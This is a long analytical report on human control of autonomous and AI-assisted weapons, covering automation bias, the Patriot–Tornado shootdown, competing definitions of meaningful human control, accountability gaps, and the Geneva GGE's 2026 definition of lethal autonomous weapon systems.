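3. The operators saw a symbol on their screen that indicated such a missile coming straight at them.
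4. The battery queried the object electronically and received no reply.
5. The operators had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry listed eight groups of contributing factors. The criteria in the Patriot's computer were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators had no wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft could use.

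The board found that Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. FlightGlobal described the operators as newly trained, but the ministry's summary described them as fully trained, though for generic threats.

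Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the findings to parliament, said no single cause was to blame. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, says American investigators similarly found that the operators had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and that there had been no negligence. The second aircraft belonged to the US Navy, and its pilot, Nathan White, died while returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004).

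Automation bias in the operators' minds is at most part of the explanation for the Tornado's loss. They made an independent check, the electronic query, but it failed because of a fault in the aircraft, and nothing on their screen contradicted the machine. The army had also taught them to trust it. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an organisational practice of defaulting to the automated settings, and Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that an army's procedures can cause over-reliance even if no individual is biased.

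The operators had the authority to refuse, and they had a minute to decide, which is longer than Maven's users reportedly spent on each target. But they had almost no information on which to base the decision. Narrower criteria, a working link to headquarters or the missing codes would probably have done more to protect the Tornado's crew than another minute with the same screen.

### How many errors get through?

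A short calculation shows why the reviewer's performance matters so much. All the figures in it are illustrative. Assume that a strike follows every approval:

*wrongful strikes = recommendations × machine's error rate × share of errors that the reviewer misses*

If a machine recommends 100 strikes and 10 of them are wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the errors still approves five wrongful strikes.

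A reviewer presumably misses a larger share of errors when there is less time for each review. Suppose every two minutes of review halves the number of errors that remain. A reviewer with two minutes then misses 50% of the errors, and one with four minutes misses 25%. The table applies the same assumption to the pace of 80 approvals an hour that an official described for Maven, and to the twenty-second reviews that Israeli officers described.

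| Time for each review | Reviews an hour | Errors missed | Wrongful strikes per 100 recommendations | Wrongful strikes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 15 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 50% | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 45 seconds | 80 | 77% | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| 20 seconds | 180 | 89% | 8.9 | 16.0 |

Faster review leads to more wrongful strikes because the reviewer handles more recommendations and catches a smaller share of the errors in them. When the pace rises from 30 to 80 reviews an hour, a factor of 2.7, wrongful strikes increase by a factor of four. At twenty seconds per review, the reviewer stops only about one error in nine.

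The assumption about halving overstates how much slow review helps, because some errors stay hidden however long a person looks. Suppose four of the ten errors come from an old database that still lists a school as part of a naval base, as reportedly happened at Minab, and the reviewer checks the targets against the same database. Those four wrongful strikes would still be approved even if the reviewer spent an hour on each target.

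If analysts working without a machine chose a wrong target eight times in 100, using the machine with a two-minute review would reduce the errors to five. With a 45-second review the advantage would almost disappear, and with a 20-second review the analysts alone would do better. But an army that can find targets faster will probably attack more of them. With the two-minute review, 300 recommendations would lead to 15 wrongful strikes, nearly twice the eight that analysts alone would cause with 100 targets, even though each strike would be less likely to be a mistake.

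A more accurate machine could also reduce the reviewer's influence. Suppose engineers cut the error rate from 10% to 2%, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees a mistake, goes from missing half of them to missing 90%. Wrongful strikes fall from 5 to 1.8 per 100 recommendations, but the number the reviewer prevents falls from 5 to 0.2 per 100, which makes the reviewer nearly irrelevant. The lower casualties are a benefit, but a government that has promised to keep people in control cannot cite them as evidence that it has kept the promise.

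### What helps reviewers catch mistakes?

Skitka tested the most obvious remedies in a second experiment, and they did poorly. The experiment used the same simulator with 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Some were told that they *must* verify the aid's output, and some saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Adding a second crew member made no difference either, although that person also had arithmetic problems to solve.

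The result suggests that a rule requiring two officers to confirm an order may not keep a weapon under control. Both officers may trust the same screen, and each may also rely on the other.

Teaching students about automation bias itself worked better. Those who learned about the two kinds of error, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But learning about automation bias did not reduce errors of omission, in which students missed something that nobody had mentioned.

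Feeling responsible may help people check automation more carefully. In an experiment in computerised cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming evidence that had not been there. An officer's honest statement that they checked a target is therefore weak evidence that they did.

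The design of the display also matters. In a 2001 study of pilots in icy conditions, cited by Cummings and Guerlain, Sarter and Schroeder found that accurate advice improved performance but wrong advice made pilots perform worse than they did with no aid. They recommended that a display give information rather than instructions, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A targeting display could do this by showing an officer the images and reports before the software's verdict, so that the officer forms a view first. This would take longer, which is a problem when a target may move.

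Explanations are less certain to help. They made the Israeli participants more thoughtful but also less averse to the machine, which is an improvement only if the machine is reliable enough to justify the extra trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti to support designs that make people verify the output independently, and note that simplistic or confusing explanations can increase misplaced trust.

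The cadets' results suggest that military education can help too. They switched answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whatever kind of adviser it was, while the civilians hardly responded to the description. Relying on testing is sensible for a soldier who cannot inspect the software, but in the experiment the "tested" advice was no more accurate than the rest. Soldiers who learn to rely on certification are safe only if the certification is sound, so this kind of training moves much of the burden to the people who test the system.

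### The third test again

The third test of the French distinction was whether people have more control over weapons on the permitted side. The evidence does not show that approval guarantees control, so a government could not be sure of passing this test by requiring a person to approve every strike, as Pribetich seems to want. Approval lets a person stop a strike, but how often they would do so correctly depends on their time, their training and the information they have.

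The Patriot case may lend some support to France's official definition, which relies on limits that commanders set in advance, because it shows how much such limits matter. The stored criteria for an anti-radiation missile were in effect a target profile, and the board thought a narrower one would have suited the threat better.

But the French scheme also depends on people who supervise the weapon and take over when necessary. Someone watching a loitering munition has to notice that it is about to hit the wrong vehicle even though its software reports that everything is normal. This situation leads to errors of omission, which Skitka's training failed to reduce. Supervising a weapon in flight could therefore be harder than judging a recommendation, which shows the person where to look.

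The French definition puts a weapon in the same class whether its supervisors would catch nine errors in ten or only one. An army could test its supervisors during exercises by inserting known errors into target lists and counting how many they reject, as airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons among real scans. If the supervisors approved nearly all the errors, the army would have to slow the reviews, give the supervisors better evidence, or stop describing their approval as control.

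## What does human control require?

Human control requires, at a minimum, that someone understands what a weapon is likely to do and can be held responsible for the result. The main accounts of *meaningful human control*, a phrase campaigners introduced in 2013, mostly agree on this. They differ on whether a person must consider each attack separately, and on how far strict limits can make up for a lack of attention.

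Two cases show the differences. In the first ("the gun"), a warship on the open sea has its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. A sailor watches and can abort, but nobody approves the shots. In the second ("the list"), software lists targets on land, an officer approves each one after about twenty seconds, and a crew bombs the coordinates.

### What the person must know

British ministers had promised parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But a Ministry of Defence doctrine note of 2011 called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and thought this could be entirely legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that the promise meant little until the government explained what control consisted of. The organisation proposed three requirements for every individual attack:

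- **Information.** Operators and planners know enough about the target area, the aims of the mission, the effects of the weapon, and why anyone or anything has suggested this object as a target.
- **Action.** A person starts the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

An officer who acts on a software-generated list of targets performs a positive act and is easy to identify afterwards, but probably doesn't know why the software picked a particular house. Article 36 (2015) said explicitly that pressing a button on a computer's instruction is not enough for human control.

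The gun is harder to classify. Article 36 noted that people defend such guns on the grounds that the operator understands the sensor and controls where and how long the gun runs, but it complained that British doctrine did not say how tight the limits on place and time had to be. It accepted that one attack may include several target objects, so switching on the gun against a salvo of missiles could be the positive act that starts a single attack. In its view, control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target and its surroundings. Shooting down a salvo over an empty sea needs little such thought compared with hunting armoured vehicles across a province for three days.

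The same paper contains an objection to the position that France's Defence Ethics Committee wrote down eight years later. Article 36 pointed out that people would set some mission parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon, and held that this alone is clearly not enough. France also asks for testing, a commander's assessment and a chain of responsibility, but its mission framework does not oblige anyone to consider the particular attack.

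The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group of academics, asked for more in 2014. It wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that armies have fought without full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even a thrown rock cannot be recalled. They argued that a standard hardly ever met in war cannot be used to identify what is new about autonomy. They based their own conditions on how people already use weapons: informed decisions, enough information to judge lawfulness, and proper testing and training.

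Horowitz and Scharre illustrate the absence of control with a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person knows nothing about the shot. They count supervised defensive systems like the gun, which at least 30 countries had in 2015, as controlled because people set the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the system on, and can turn it off.

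For Horowitz and Scharre, whether the list leaves a human in control would depend on the officer. A fast decision alone would not rule out control, because they regard a fighter pilot as in control when firing at an aircraft beyond visual range, even though the pilot may have seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors. The pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon and the situation. An officer who has followed the operation all week might do the same with a name on a screen, but one who only checks that the target is male is close to the person with the light. Horowitz and Scharre also let operators rely on other people's decisions, as long as they don't trust them blindly. With the list, though, software did much of the earlier work, and it cannot be held responsible for its part.

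### What the whole system must respond to

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory in the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The process may fail to respond to reasons, as when someone with severe agoraphobia sees a good reason to go out and help a stranger in the street but is unable to do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to a combination of people, software and machines, and derive two conditions for human control.

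*Tracking* requires the combination to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what would have happened if the facts had been different. For example, a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs seemed to do it very well, but it was checking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record is therefore not enough if the system has been responding to the wrong thing.

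*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. This person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when the crash happens, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

The gun probably satisfies tracking. If a civilian aircraft approached, the gun's limits on speed and heading would probably make it hold fire, and this situation seldom arises on the open sea. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designers can help to satisfy tracking by changing the surroundings, for instance by giving self-driving cars their own lanes, and an empty sea has much the same effect. The gun probably satisfies tracing too, because a captain can understand its few rules and knows who will have to explain a mistake.

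In the list example, suppose a family moved into the house yesterday. If neither the software nor the officer would detect this, the combination fails tracking, however many people approve the strike. But if the software reliably detected such facts, and a commander understood the software and accepted responsibility for it, the combination could pass the test even if the officer barely looked at the screen. Article 36 would not accept that, because it wants people to have the information themselves in every attack.

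Control in this sense doesn't guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants. If the Israeli officers' account of Lavender is right, the army decided to accept fifteen civilian deaths for one junior militant and may have got roughly that result. In that case, critics should object to the policy, and more human control would not help.

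The theory's weak point is the word "relevant". Someone has to decide whose reasons count, and which of those reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this is a moral choice. Two officials could therefore agree on every technical fact about a weapon and still disagree on whether it passes the theory's test.

### Limits that reduce what a person must judge

The ICRC bases its view of human control on the law of armed conflict, and it places most of that control before a weapon is activated. Since 2021 it has called for a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricts all others. Its December 2025 position paper gives the legal reasoning.

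One proposed ban would cover weapons whose functioning and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. The ICRC argues that using such a weapon is equivalent to firing blind. The most likely examples are weapons whose machine-learning software changes after activation, and some swarms in which the drones' interactions produce behaviour that nobody planned. The French Defence Ethics Committee would permit the munition that keeps learning in flight, provided it stays in its assigned valley, but the ICRC would probably forbid it.

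The other ban would cover weapons that target people. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it can look similar to a sensor, and a wound can turn a lawful target into a protected person within seconds. If an army used many of these weapons, they might strike soldiers already lying injured. The ICRC thinks this could amount to denial of quarter, the crime of fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The French definitions contain no separate rule for weapons that target people.

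For all remaining autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants these limits:

- The weapon attacks only objects that are military by nature.
- Users limit how long it operates, over what area, and how many targets it engages.
- They use it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- As far as feasible, a person supervises it and can intervene and deactivate it in time. Otherwise it must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

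In August 2026 the ICRC was still asking states to amend the text under discussion in Geneva to include the ban on targeting people and the limit to military objects.

The gun satisfies all four limits on the open sea, but it would break the rule on civilians in a strait full of ferries. The hunt across the province would also break that rule, even with excellent software. The list is outside the paper's scope, but approval by an officer who judges almost nothing is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's principle that people must judge whether each attack is lawful.

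### The gun and the list compared

| Account | The gun | The list | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Probably controlled, if the limits are tight | Not controlled | What people know about each attack |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Controlled | Not controlled if the officer approves by reflex | Informed decisions, testing and training |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Controlled in suitable surroundings | Depends on the software and on who understands it | Response to reasons, and a person who can answer |
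| ICRC | Acceptable within its limits | Not covered | Targets, surroundings, limits and supervision |

Article 36 and Horowitz and Scharre rank the gun above the list for human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would usually do the same, but better software could change their ranking. The ICRC does not compare the two. None of them treats approval as enough by itself.

The ranking also depends on the details. If the officer had an hour and independent photographs for each target, and the ship moved into a harbour with light aircraft overhead, the list would be under better control than the gun. It does not matter in either case whether the weapon can change its own rules, the property France uses to draw its line. Only the ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons comes close to that criterion. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open the possibility that highly autonomous weapons could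 remain under meaningful control, given better technology and institutions and the right kind of operation.

### Has practice lowered the standard?

Not everyone accepts that the gun is well controlled. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues the automated and autonomous features of 28 air-defence systems. It also examines five cases where such systems shot down the wrong aircraft: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020.

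They found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision as machines took over more tasks. The operators' remaining role is "minimal but impossibly complex". They have little to do most of the time, but in an emergency they must work out within seconds what a complicated system has concluded and whether it is wrong. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, for instance, covers its last 1,500 metres in five seconds, which gives the sailor beside the gun less time than the officer with the list.

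More broadly, Bode and Watts conclude that an unspoken norm, or shared idea of what is appropriate, has emerged that allows less human control than before. They also conclude that this norm undercuts the attempt in Geneva to agree on a standard. No government announced that a reduced role for people was acceptable, but armed forces bought these systems and used them for decades. When problems arose, they adjusted their tactics without asking whether they should go on automating.

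Horowitz and Scharre draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. They argue that a good definition of control should include defensive systems, because these have existed for decades without raising significant questions about their legality. If Bode and Watts are right, this method builds the lowered standard into the definition. But in Horowitz and Scharre's view, excluding these guns would mean condemning weapons that protect crews at little risk to civilians.

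The evidence supports Bode and Watts more strongly on supervision than on norms. At least 89 armed forces use air-defence systems, so five failures can show how supervision breaks down but not how often. In some of these incidents, including the loss of the Tornado, people decided to fire, so the cases involve poor human decisions as much as machines that fire unaided. States may also consider weak supervision acceptable only for a last defence against missiles. However, there are signs that weak supervision is spreading. The ICRC reports a trend towards looser constraints on where, and against what, armed forces may use autonomous weapons, and gives loitering munitions as an example.

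Bode and Watts propose three conditions that the operator must meet in each specific use of force. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it is known to go wrong, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's conclusion instead of over-trusting it. They should also be able to abort. The officer with the list doesn't meet the scrutiny condition, and the sailor with five seconds probably doesn't either. The ICRC, like Horowitz and Scharre, accepts that a commander's earlier choices can meet much of this requirement. That seems right for an empty sea, where there is little to scrutinise, but it is much less convincing when friendly or civilian aircraft may be nearby, as they were for the Patriot crews.

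### Who answers for a wrongful strike?

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued, in an article called *Killer Robots*, that nobody may be answerable for what an autonomous weapon does. Sparrow imagined an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. To fight justly, in Sparrow's view, an army must be able to hold someone responsible for such deaths, and every candidate is unsuitable:

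- The programmers may have warned the army about the machine's limits, and they cannot foresee every choice of a machine that learns.
- The commander sent the machine but did not determine which targets it would choose.
- The machine made the choice, but nobody can punish a machine in any meaningful way.

Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such a weapon. The argument is strongest for machines whose choices go well beyond their orders, which is roughly the class that France forbids. It is much weaker for the gun, whose behaviour follows from a few settings that the crew can adjust.

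The usual reply is that the commander is responsible. This works better as direct responsibility for using the weapon than as *command responsibility*, the narrower legal rule under which commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. That rule fits machines badly because a machine cannot commit a crime, so there is no guilty subordinate. The ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. Roorda's defence of NATO procedures also implies that the commander is directly responsible, since a commander who follows them will use the weapon only where it behaves as intended, and one who uses it elsewhere is at fault.

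Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work at a distance, but doubt that commanders understand enough to exercise it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before launch: the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in the place where it will be used, how much supervision it needs, whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether an enemy could hack it, and how well its operators are trained. A rule requiring generals to know all this would not ensure that they do.

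They also describe how a gap can arise when everyone acts in good faith. The programmers know the weapon's weaknesses but regard its use as the army's responsibility. The commander accepts responsibility for its use but overestimates what it can do. Nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires.

Criminal law adds a further difficulty, because guilt usually requires knowledge or intention, whereas some kinds of civil liability require little more than having caused the harm. The statute of the International Criminal Court, for example, makes it a crime to *intentionally* direct attacks at civilians. A commander who sends a munition after tanks has not committed this crime if the munition hits a bus, though the state may still owe reparation. The seven-state outline annexed to France's 2024 submission holds states responsible for wrongful acts involving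 partially autonomous weapons and calls on them to create legal means of investigating such acts. It adds that individual responsibility "can never be transferred to machines", but this doesn't establish that any person is to blame.

Armies already cause deaths for which nobody is punished, so it would be unfair to compare autonomous weapons with perfect accountability. Horowitz and Scharre give the Patriot shootdowns as an example of the accountability gap. When a Patriot shot down a Tornado, people had chosen to fire, and American investigators found no negligence. So there can be an accountability gap even when a person makes the final decision.

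Whether partial autonomy narrows the gap or hides it depends on what the commander could foresee. Suppose the commander ordered a search of 100 square kilometres. If staff had warned that it would probably produce ten false matches, the commander knowingly took that risk and can answer for it. If nobody had measured the error rate, we might still blame the commander for not asking, much as we blame a drunk driver for drinking. But if nobody could have known the rate, the commander's signature shows only who gave the order, not who was at fault. The French definition treats all three situations alike, so it hides the gap in the last one.

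The list can hide it more thoroughly because an officer's name appears beside every strike, even though that officer may know less about the target than the analysts who trained the software or the superiors who set the pace.

### Is the phrase too vague to regulate by?

A common objection to "meaningful human control" is that governments could sign a treaty containing the phrase and change nothing. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), pointed out early on that the phrase had become ambiguous. Article 36 had asked for control over individual attacks, but others had dropped those words, so their version could mean control over weapon systems, critical functions or individual attacks.

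Whether the gun and the list count as under human control depends on this choice. If control means control over the *weapon*, both cases pass, because the sailor can switch the gun off and the crew decides when to release the bomb. If it means control over the *critical functions*, the gun fails because it selects and engages targets unaided, while the list formally passes because an officer approves each target. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) suggests this reading by describing fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. If it means control over *individual attacks*, the answer depends on what counts as one attack. The ICRC treats each engagement of a particular object as a separate attack.

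Even supporters of meaningful human control acknowledge that the term is poorly defined. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition it could become "an empty platitude", and Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that its supporters have not settled its content.

Defenders of the term "meaningful human control" can point out that the law of war is full of open terms. Nobody can calculate when civilian harm becomes "excessive", and Article 36 says that finding that point takes moral judgement, yet few people would abolish the proportionality rule. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a formula. But armed forces have manuals, training and decades of argument to help them apply proportionality, and much less to help them apply meaningful human control. The comparison suggests that an open term can work once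 states have given it some content.

Several writers have tried to supply that content. Cook proposes judging each weapon by time, geography and discernment. An inspector could check time and geography from a weapon's settings, as with most of the ICRC's limits, but would need trials to check discernment. ISMLLW's *Autonomous Weapon Systems (AWS)* (2025), a presentation from a society of military lawyers, adds control over the surroundings through barriers, warning signs and no-fly zones. Governments can use such conditions without adopting the phrase. CNAS (2015) presented its researchers' conditions to the Geneva meeting but declined to say whether the phrase was useful or whether the CCW should adopt it.

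France avoids the word "meaningful" and refers to *sufficient* human control. In its view, this requires the conditions already described, such as informed decisions, monitoring, and the ability to predict and explain the weapon's behaviour. It also requires people to set the weapon's rules of use and engagement, and to be able to judge distinction, proportionality and precautions.

This list is more specific than anything in Article 36's first paper, and the gun satisfies it. It may be too strict for some weapons that France permits. French doctrine allows loitering munitions to fly out of contact, but their crews cannot monitor their reliability while they do. France leaves itself room by saying that control can take various forms at various stages, and that most of these duties apply "to the extent required by international humanitarian law". Governments disagree about what that law requires,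 so each could interpret the list as strictly or as loosely as it interprets the law.

The duty to predict and explain is the most promising answer to the charge of vagueness, because an army could test whether officers meet it. Before officers take command of a weapon, examiners could show them recorded situations, ask what the weapon would do in each, and compare their answers with what it actually did. Nineteen correct answers out of twenty would give an officer some claim to control the weapon, but ten would not. Governments would still have to agree on a pass mark and a fair choice of situations, but these are easier to negotiate than a definition of "meaningful" control.

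## What did the Geneva talks adopt in place of the distinction?

The talks produced a broad definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), along with bans and conditions of use for the weapons it covers. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted this text on 4 September 2026 in report CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The definition can cover both weapons that France would call fully autonomous and weapons it would call partially autonomous. The text keeps France's criterion, whether a weapon can leave the limits that people have set for it, as one of several conditions of use.

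### From expert meetings to two tiers

The CCW states agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings on these weapons, according to Digital Watch, and the first took place in 2014. In 2017 they replaced the meetings with the GGE (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The GGE adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, including one that people must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. In 2021 a review conference failed to agree on negotiating a treaty. The GGE's 2023 report listed practical measures for the first time but asked states to take them only "where necessary", as India's delegate recalled in a debate (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, machine transcript). Later in 2023 the CCW states told the group to formulate elements of an instrument, and it spent thirty days of formal meetings on this between 2024 and 2026.

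By then many states favoured a "two-tier" approach, in which a treaty prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. They did not all want the same weapons in the prohibited tier. Human Rights Watch would put there any weapon that inherently operates without meaningful human control, and any that targets people. At the GGE's last session, the European Union's delegate supported bans on four kinds of LAWS:

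- those of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering;
- those that are inherently indiscriminate;
- those whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires in the circumstances of their use;
- those that no army could use in accordance with international humanitarian law (IHL).

Nothing on this list corresponds to the French ban on weapons that can change their own rules. The four bans concern what a weapon would do to people and whether its users could foresee it. France would forbid the munition because it tries the next valley when the first is empty. Under the four bans, its legality would depend on what is in the valleys. If both are desert with no vehicles except tanks, the munition could stay in the regulated tier. If the next valley has a town with hundreds of similar-looking trucks, the army probably could not lawfully use it there.

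The regulated tier also works differently from France's permitted class. France's Defence Ethics Committee wrote limits and safeguards into its definition of a partially autonomous weapon, so it is unclear what to call a weapon that lacks them but cannot change its own rules. Such a weapon is still a LAWS in a two-tier scheme, and an army that uses it without limits breaks the rules. France and six other European states had already combined the distinction with the two-tier scheme in their 2024 proposal, which made full autonomy one of several grounds for a ban.

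The bans add little to existing law. Just before the GGE adopted its report, Turkey's delegate said for the record that paragraphs containing the word "must", such as 31, 32 and 34, reflect states' existing obligations. Anything new therefore had to come from the definition and the conditions of use.

### How the definition changed

From 2024 the GGE worked on a "rolling text" that its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of comments. The definition in every version concerns a system that works without human intervention, but the rest of its wording changed.

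| Date | What makes up the system | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | An "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | Identifies "and/or" selects a target, and engages it |
| December 2025 | A "functionally integrated combination" | Identifies, selects and engages a target |
| 31 August 2026 (Chair's proposal) | Weapons and components that "operate together" | Identifies, selects and engages a target "with lethal force" |
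| 4 September 2026 (adopted) | A combination "operating together" | Is capable of all three, "in a way that results in loss of life" |

The "and/or" in the 2024 definition could have covered a weapon that recognises tanks but leaves an officer to choose which one to attack. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that delegates debated a revised definition in September 2025, along with some wording from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on the critical functions. By December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) required a system to perform all three functions to meet the definition.

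Delegates spent much of the last session discussing the reference to death. South Korea, Russia and others wanted one because the group's mandate concerns *lethal* weapons. Panama's delegate asked whether a weapon that cost a civilian a limb would then fall outside the definition. Under sub-paragraph (b) of the definition, which is paragraph 25 of the report, a system that can kill remains a LAWS even if a particular use only injures people or destroys objects.

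### Why capability decides

A few hours before the adoption, in den Bosch read out the understandings on the basis of which the group had agreed to paragraph 25. According to the United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them. It does not matter why engineers designed a system or what its main function is.

China had asked for a narrower definition, limited to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate argued on 31 August that the draft would otherwise cover munitions that light up or mark a battlefield, because in extreme circumstances these can hit and kill someone. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair replied that armies often use weapons for purposes their designers did not intend, and gave the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be highly effective against tanks. Pakistan's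 delegate added that if the definition depended on the outcome of an attack instead of a weapon's capability, nobody could tell whether a weapon was a LAWS until it had fired.

Under a definition based on capability, Phalanx also seems to be a LAWS even when its crew has set it to wait for their approval, because it can still fire by itself and can fire at aircraft with people in them. Other definitions leave that case open. Czechia's delegate had warned against a definition that automatically included air defences and other systems that must react to incoming threats within seconds. The Chair's understandings contain no exemption for such systems.

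People choose a target profile for every autonomous weapon, but under sub-paragraph (a) that choice does not exclude the weapon from the definition. The Chair explained that a system is still a LAWS if people have set only a category of targets and the system determines which objects in that category to attack. This seems right, because someone decided which radar emissions Harpy should look for, and if that were enough to exclude it, the definition would cover hardly any existing weapon.

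### A specific group of targets

A weapon falls outside the definition when the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack have determined the specific target or a "specific group of targets". According to the Chair, they must have determined this group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation.

On 1 September, Norway's delegate had explained how Norway understood the draft. An enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target. "That convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" is a specific group, because its members are together in one place at one time. "Enemy vehicles" is only a category. On Norway's reading, three identified combatants in different parts of the battlefield are not a specific group, which is odd, since a person has chosen each of them.

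The ICRC, Bangladesh, Colombia and Panama preferred "group of specific targets", which would have required a person to determine every member. The Chair rejected this because it would make the word "group" superfluous. But the word order matters in practice. If an ambulance joined the convoy after the commander had identified the convoy, a munition that chooses for itself among the vehicles could hit the ambulance. The munition would still be outside the definition because a person had determined the group.

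Other delegates worried about the time between choosing a target and striking it. Ireland's delegate argued that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates. Brazil therefore proposed that a weapon should fall outside the definition only if its users had also determined the moment and circumstances of the strike. The Chair's draft of 31 August included the moment. Turkey's delegate objected that loitering munitions and fire-and-forget missiles would then count as LAWS even when a person had chosen the target. Singapore's delegate said that nobody can fix in advance the exact moment when a torpedo will hit a moving ship. Britain suggested replacing the moment with "circumstances", and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack".

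Turkey and Singapore had a good case against the word "moment", but they did not answer Ireland's point. A missile might reach a chosen car in twenty seconds, while a loitering munition or a buried weapon might wait hours or days for the same car, long enough for the owner's children to get in. The understandings the Chair read out on the last day concern who determines the targets and do not mention timing.

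### The resemblance to the American rules

This exclusion closely resembles the American "semi-autonomous" class, in which an operator selects the targets. A whole type of tank does not count as a specific group under either text. The Geneva wording is looser in one respect, because planners as well as operators can determine the target, possibly at headquarters and well before the launch.

The consequences differ more. The Pentagon's directive still limits the time and area in which semi-autonomous weapons may attack, whereas the report's conditions of use don't cover weapons outside the Geneva definition. France's delegate pointed out that this does not create a legal void, since IHL applies to every weapon. But the conditions exist because states thought the general rules needed spelling out for weapons that meet the definition, and a munition that picks vehicles out of a convoy raises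 some of the same problems.

The new definition does not resolve the American puzzle of the tank formation that scatters before a swarm of drones arrives. On Norway's reading, the tanks stop being a specific group once they separate. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, the drones would become LAWS partway through the mission.

This exclusion is also awkward to combine with a test of capability. A Harop that can work without approval is always capable of finding its own target, but whether it is excluded depends on whether its crew sends it at one radar they have chosen or sends it to search. Lawyers who review the weapon before the army buys it have no attack to examine, so they would presumably have to treat it as a LAWS.

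### Where France's categories end up

The table applies the definition, as the Chair explained it, to weapons discussed earlier.

| Weapon | In French usage | Under the Geneva definition |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone with no autonomous firing mode | Neither class | Not a LAWS |
| Fire-and-forget missile aimed at a chosen target | Partially autonomous | Not a LAWS, because a person determined the target |
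| Phalanx | Partially autonomous or automated | LAWS |
| Harop, searching without human approval | Partially autonomous | LAWS |
| Munition sent to hunt armoured vehicles in one valley | Partially autonomous | LAWS |
| The same munition, programmed to try the next valley by itself | Fully autonomous | LAWS |

All the weapons that France would call partially autonomous, except the missile, are LAWS. The definition treats the munition that must stay in its valley the same as the one that can leave.

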